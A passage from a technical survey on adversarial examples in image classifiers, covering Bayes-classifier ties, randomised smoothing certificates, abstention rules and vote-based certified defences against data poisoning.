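If the Bayes classifier is known, these lead to different observations:

| Explanation | Small attacks on the Bayes classifier | Network's error on unaltered inputs | Accuracy after making the network robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labels | fail for at least one Bayes classifier | lowest possible | can stay the same |
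| Incomplete learning | fail for at least one Bayes classifier | above the lowest possible | can rise |
| Fragile optimum | succeed for every Bayes classifier | lowest possible | has to fall |

The causes can also occur together. One can separate them for a single successful attack by computing both class weights at the altered image. If the Bayes classifier also gives the wrong label there, the optimum is fragile. If it gives the right label, the next step is to check whether ordinary inputs ever fall in the region where the network and the Bayes classifier disagree.

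On the symmetric images, the Bayes classifier withstands small attacks, so a fragile optimum cannot explain the network's vulnerability. Incomplete learning, in the sense of avoidable errors on ordinary images, is also an unlikely explanation, because the network made no test errors in 12 of the 15 tasks. The results best fit the explanation that the network is vulnerable where the choice of label has almost no effect on accuracy. Richardson and Weiss blame suboptimal learning methods, but their term also covers a network that is accurate on the data and wrong next to it.

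They also trained networks with TRADES, which penalises boundaries close to the data. Only one setting gave a robust network, and that network was significantly less accurate than the Bayes classifier. If free labels were the whole problem, TRADES should have produced a robust network without loss of accuracy. The network or its training may therefore have been unable to find the robust classifier even when the penalty favoured it.

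*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) provides more recent evidence of incomplete learning. Five kinds of network were trained on 50,000 images of animal faces, produced by a generative model that supplies the exact probability of each class. The best possible accuracy was 99.77%, and the networks reached between 97.0% and 98.0%. Longer training closed the gap. These figures are for unaltered images, but avoidable errors on 2% of images could leave far more than 2% open to an adversary's attack if many other images lie close to the regions where the errors occur.

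The case that even an optimal classifier is fragile rests partly on theory. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives upper limits on the robustness of every classifier when the data come from a smooth generative model, which turns similar random inputs into similar images. If such a model produces both classes from one connected space of inputs, some images of one class must lie right next to images of the other. Richardson and Weiss generate each class separately, which leaves gaps between the classes, so their robust Bayes classifiers don't contradict these limits. Experiments are needed to determine which description fits real photographs better.

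### Networks trained on an exact tie

The experiment by Lunk and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, with data, of how networks label a region where the classes are tied. The classes are evenly mixed inside a square, so either label is equally accurate there. Outside the square, the more common class has probability 0.9, and the best possible accuracy overall is 80%. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, either without a defence, with adversarial training, or with a penalty on how strongly the score varies within the adversary's reach.

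The undefended network had the highest accuracy on unaltered inputs and the lowest under every attack. Both defences made the boundary inside the square much shorter. Lunk and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 100 to 10,000. With undefended training, accuracy approached 80%, but the measure of the score's irregularity remained orders of magnitude higher than with the penalty. More data brought the network close to the lowest standard risk without making its boundary regular, as expected if the standard risk does not constrain the labels in the square.

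However, the attack results don't isolate the effect of the tie. Outside the square, one label in ten differs from the majority label, and a network that memorises those labels becomes fragile there too. Measuring accuracy under attack only inside the square would separate the two effects.

As the training set grows and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, the penalised networks provably approach a Bayes classifier that minimises the average size of the score's gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof requires data everywhere in the region, so it doesn't cover ties where there is no data. The complexity term comes from weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone gave a larger network no robustness, so a general preference for simple networks was not enough to select a robust classifier.

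### Confident labels far from any photograph

Nearly all possible images look like random noise, and no photograph comes anywhere near them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how networks label this space. They started from random noise and changed the image step by step until the network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. After collecting many such images, they estimated in how many directions these vary, using

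(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where the variances are those along the principal directions of the sample. The result is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and equals the number of dimensions if it is the same in all of them.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. For a network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness, the images it confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of these dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10. The contrast was similar for larger images. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the images it matched to a meaningless string of letters varied in as many dimensions as those it matched to a real description.

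Among 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions were less robust. This correlation supports the idea that labels in the empty space matter, but robust training could change dimension and robustness independently. The search also starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so the samples probably keep much of the noise's variation. The high dimension would then mainly mean that every class has a confident region close to almost any noise image.

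Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large regions must also pass close to real images. Their simplified model replaces a class region with an ellipsoid. As the region's dimension rises, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by up to 8/255, so it can move an image by at most 1.74. The model therefore illustrates the trend but doesn't explain why attacks of the usual size succeed.

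### Images that people dispute

Images that people label differently are a natural place to look for ties in data. As *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes, CIFAR-10H records the distribution of human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and the ambiguous images are typically too coarse to determine their class. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants who saw the same image twice gave it a different label 17% of the time, although some of these changes may have been slips.

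If the labels of disputed images were arbitrary, separately trained networks should often disagree about them. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight networks on FER+, a set of faces labelled by expression. The networks disagreed with each other on 54% of the 2,571 images that annotators disputed, and on 19% of the 1,001 that they didn't. So ambiguity does make the networks' labels less stable. But all eight networks gave the same label to each of the other 1,195 disputed images, which doesn't look arbitrary. Some of these images may be far from a tie, since people can disagree without splitting evenly. Others may be ties that the networks resolve the same way because they learned from the same data.

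These comparisons used unaltered images. A more direct test would check whether a network can be fooled by smaller changes to evenly disputed images than to undisputed ones.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images on which adversarially trained networks disagree and asked whether people find those images ambiguous. They used four such networks and eight ImageNet classes, including lion and race car. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one network confidently assigned to the first class and the other to the second. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, and each of the 1,008 images received ten judgements.

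The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, whereas the participants would have split about evenly if the pictures had been ties. The networks matched individual choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to divide them.

The networks' poor result is partly due to the design. The two networks always choose opposite classes, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to create the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

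Most of these disagreements between networks therefore can't come from pictures that people find ambiguous. The networks could still disagree because their training data doesn't determine how to label these pictures, which Reznik and colleagues generated and which don't necessarily look natural. People can recognise a lion in a picture unlike any training photograph, but a network can call it a race car without increasing its training error.

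## Voting defences that state a rule for ties

Some defences choose the label by a vote, either among predictions for noisy copies of one input or among separately trained models. Votes can tie, so these defences need a rule for ties, and the rule affects what they can guarantee. A tied vote differs from a tie between the classes because the vote depends on the models, whereas η, the probability of class 1, depends only on the data.

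### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and makes many copies of the input with random noise added to each. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. They leave the smoothed classifier undefined at inputs where two labels tie for most likely.

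For a neural network, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the prediction procedure estimates them:

1. Run the base classifier on n noisy copies and count the labels.
2. Take the two most common labels and calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split their votes at least as unevenly.
3. If this probability is at most α, return the most common label. Otherwise, abstain.

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) gives an example in which 20 noisy copies of a radio signal split 14 to 6 between two labels. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven with probability 0.115, so at α = 0.05 the classifier abstains. At α = 0.001, the value Cohen and colleagues use, the classifier needs a split of at least 67 to 33 among 100 copies to return a label, but only about 5,165 to 4,835 among 10,000. The procedure returns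 a label other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α.

The robustness guarantee depends on the probability p that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within a straight-line distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible base classifier:

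1. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d.
2. Of all base classifiers that give the winning label with probability p before the move, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
3. For this classifier, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 for p = 0.99, 0.64 for p = 0.9, 0.013 for p = 0.51 and zero for p = 1/2. To certify an input, Cohen and colleagues replace p with a lower confidence bound, usually computed from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, and abstain if the bound isn't above 1/2.

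### Smoothing the alternating labels

Suppose the base classifier alternates its labels on the mixed interval in cells of width 0.02, and the noise has σ = 0.1. The noisy copies of an input in the tie set spread over many cells, and almost exactly half of them get each label. At the input 0.5, p exceeds 1/2 by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the certified radius is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the procedure abstains on most inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8, which make up 40% of the data.

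The tiny majority at 0.5 comes from the few copies that land beyond 1, where every label is 1. To the left of 0, the outer interval with label 0 creates a majority for 0 in the same way. The exact smoothed classifier therefore has a single threshold at 0. At a budget of 0.1, it reduces the adversarial risk from 0.54 to the minimum of 0.275. However, detecting the majority at 0.5 would take more than 10¹³ noisy copies.

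The certificate also greatly understates the smoothed classifier's robustness, because the nearest change of label is 0.5 away. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap between the certified radius and the true distance can be unlimited, using an example where the smoothed classifier never changes its label but the certified radius at one input can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a different radius, based on how fast the classifier's output can change near the input, and tighter confidence intervals.

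Noise doesn't remove stripes that are wide compared with σ. With ten cells of width 0.2 and the same noise, about 69% of the noisy copies of an input at the centre of an interior cell get that cell's label, so the procedure returns that label with a certified radius of about 0.05.

### What abstention gains and costs

On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstained on 12% of inputs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies raised correct answers from 65% to 69% of inputs and wrong answers from 23% to 30%, so most of the abstentions with 100 copies had prevented errors.

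The abstention rate can be much higher if the base classifier handles the noise badly. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports abstention on 68% of samples in one dataset with ordinary noise, compared with 8% with noise restricted to certain features of the traffic. This comparison favours the restricted noise because the model had trained with it.

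How to count abstentions depends on what a test measures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) argues that leaving them out would overstate a certified guarantee. But when it measures how well a defence stops attacks, it requires the model to answer every time, because a model that refuses to answer would trivially defeat many attacks.

An adversary may also want the classifier to abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that moving an input by slightly less than its certified radius can bring the vote close to one half. The smoothed classifier's label stays the same, but the procedure abstains most of the time. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear majority. If its probability has to stay above some q, the calculation in the proof gives

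σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.51. Within the smaller radius, a vote among 1,000 copies at α = 0.001 ends in abstention at most about once in a thousand times. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses a formula of this form for systems that act in several steps, and the event it certifies can include never abstaining.

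*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a related method that labels each pixel of an image separately. It abstains on a pixel unless the leading label's probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ of at least 1/2. Each label it gives is then robust within a radius of at least σ Φ⁻¹(τ), so a higher τ guarantees a larger radius but causes more abstentions.

When a model abstains, a fallback has to decide, such as a person or a slower program. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an attack on this fallback. The adversary plants a hidden trigger during training, and inputs that carry the trigger can no longer be certified. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. The experiments used certifiers that compute bounds layer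 by layer, not randomised smoothing, but any system with a limited fallback has the same weakness.

### Chow's rule

An older rule for abstaining, Chow's rule, uses the class probabilities instead of votes. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. Answering costs on average the smaller of η and 1 − η, so abstaining is at least as good if

c ≤ η ≤ 1 − c.

With more than two classes, the classifier abstains when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the loss for abstaining, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). When two classes tie at probability 1/2, answering has an expected loss of 1/2, so abstaining is better whenever c is below 1/2. On the mixed interval with c = 0.2, abstaining on the whole tie set reduces the average loss from 0.25 to 0.10.

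Chow's rule and smoothing can each abstain where the other gives an answer. The classes are tied at the input 0.5, so Chow's rule abstains there at c = 0.2. But if the base classifier has a single threshold at 0 and σ = 0.1, practically all noisy copies get label 1, and the certified radius would be 0.5 if we knew p exactly. The input 1.5 certainly has class 1, so Chow's rule answers 1. But if the base classifier alternates its labels finely around that input, the noisy copies split evenly and smoothing abstains.

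Chow's rule requires η, which we have to estimate in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a rough estimate can be enough, because at c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether η is 0.88 or 0.96. But according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates have large errors. At a tie without data, η is undefined and the rule gives no answer.

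### Votes from separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against poisoning, in which the adversary changes the training data instead of the input. It assigns each training example to one of k parts by a fixed formula that depends only on that example, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. If two classes tie, the class with the lower number wins. Levine and Feizi took this rule from their earlier *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020).

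Adding or removing one training example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Replacing an example counts as two changes, since the new version may belong to a different part. The certificate follows from counting votes:

1. Suppose class c wins with n_c votes and another class c′ has n_c′. A model that switches from c to c′ reduces the lead by two.
2. After r changed votes, the lead is at least n_c − n_c′ − 2r.
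3. If c has the lower number, it still wins with a lead of zero. If c′ has the lower number, c needs a lead of at least one.

The prediction is therefore safe against up to

r = ⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t) / 2⌋

changes, where t is 1 if c′ has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With several classes, the smallest value over all c′ counts. The tie rule enters only through t, a correction of one vote.

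With 50 models and a vote of 26 to 24, this correction decides whether there is any guarantee:

| Votes for class 0 | Votes for class 1 | Winner | Certificate | Worst result after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 24 | 0 | ⌊(2 − 0)/2⌋ = 1 | 25 to 25, class 0 still wins |
| 24 | 26 | 1 | ⌊(2 − 1)/2⌋ = 0 | 25 to 25, class 0 now wins |

The correction matters only if the lead is even. With two classes and an odd number of models, the votes can't tie, so the order of the classes makes no difference. With three classes, the votes of an odd number of models can still tie, for example 20, 20 and 11.

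A unanimous vote of 50 models gives a certificate of 25 for class 0 and 24 for every other class. Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 25 on CIFAR-10 for a version of the method that defends against changed labels. Only class 0, a tenth of the test images, can reach 25, so 25 is probably the smallest attack size at which fewer than half of the images are certified.

With 50 models on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was nine added or removed training images, and the vote was right on 70% of test images. Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, but each model learns from less data. With 1,000 models, the average model was right only 23% of the time. A vote can therefore split because the models are weak, even when the image's class is obvious.

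Tied classes rarely produce an exactly tied vote. If each of 50 models labelled a tied input by an independent coin flip, the vote would be 25 to 25 only 11% of the time. If the models shared a preference for one class, they might all agree.

The certificate also doesn't cover an adversary who moves the input. Suppose 50 nearest-neighbour models vote on the mixed interval. Each has its own random stripes, so the majority still changes across the interval. Unlike the 40% threshold for nearest-neighbour voting, the tie rule can't suppress these stripes, because it changes the number of votes needed to win by less than one, while the number of votes for a class has a standard deviation of about 3.5.

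### Later certificates

Several later methods still break ties in favour of the lower class number but change how this rule affects the difficulty of an attack. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), one version of the certificate compares averaged votes, which needn't be whole numbers, so a winner with the higher class number needs only a positive lead, however small, instead of a whole vote. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes. In its analysis, a model that switches from the leader to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two, while one that switches from the leader to a third class reduces it by one.

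Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that a single changed label can flip a model's vote. They calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. Suppose the two easiest models to flip in the example above need 7 and 9 changed labels. If class 1 leads 26 to 24, flipping the first model is enough, and the certificate is 6. If class 0 leads by the same margin, the adversary has to flip both and the certificate is 15, so the tie rule now changes the certificate by nine labels instead of one.

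On CIFAR-10, the newer method with 10 models certified up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than the older certificate with 1,000 models. This result is for extremely wide networks, which the method can analyse exactly.

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the original certificate, with the same correction, to networks of linked items, such as papers linked by citations. The proof requires only that each change affects a limited number of parts. But on one citation dataset, splitting the labels into 80 parts reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%, so they add artificial labels and links to each part.

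### Fixed order, a coin or no answer

Instead of using a fixed order, a method can break ties by tossing a coin, or it can abstain. Suppose again that one poisoned example turns a vote of 26 to 24 into 25 to 25. Whichever class was ahead, a coin toss changes the label half the time, and abstention gives no label. Neither rule can therefore guarantee the original label after one change, whereas the fixed order can if class 0 was ahead. Abstention does guarantee for both classes that one change doesn't produce the other label.

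The fixed order doesn't have to be secret, because its certificate assumes an adversary who knows it. An adversary who knows the order also knows that inputs from classes with high numbers are easier targets. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, a tie between airplane and truck goes to airplane only because airplane comes first in the list. If one error is worse than the other, one can number the classes so that ties lead to the less harmful error.

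We can compare the same rules for tied classes instead of tied votes. Suppose a method could recognise the tie set of the mixed interval and labelled the outer intervals correctly. At a budget of 0.1, an adversary who tries to cause as many errors as possible, and otherwise forces abstentions, achieves the following:

| Rule in the tie set | Errors without attack | Errors under attack | No answer without attack | No answer under attack |
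|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always label 0 | 0.25 | 0.29375 | 0 | 0 |
| New coin toss after the move, one attempt | 0.25 | 0.2875 | 0 | 0 |
| New coin toss after the move, unlimited attempts | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

Breaking ties with a coin toss works well against an adversary with a single attempt, who can't know how the coin will land. An adversary who can resubmit the input until the answer is wrong does as much damage as when the labels form the finest stripes. The same is true if a formula computes the toss from the input and the adversary knows the formula, because the labels then form a fixed, finely alternating pattern.

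Always choosing label 0 puts all the errors on class 1, while flipping a coin divides them between the classes. Abstaining avoids these errors but sends half of all inputs to the fallback. Under attack, these include inputs from the outer intervals, 5% of the data, which the method would otherwise have classified correctly. With or without the attack, abstaining is better than either of the other rules if an abstention is less than half as bad as an error.
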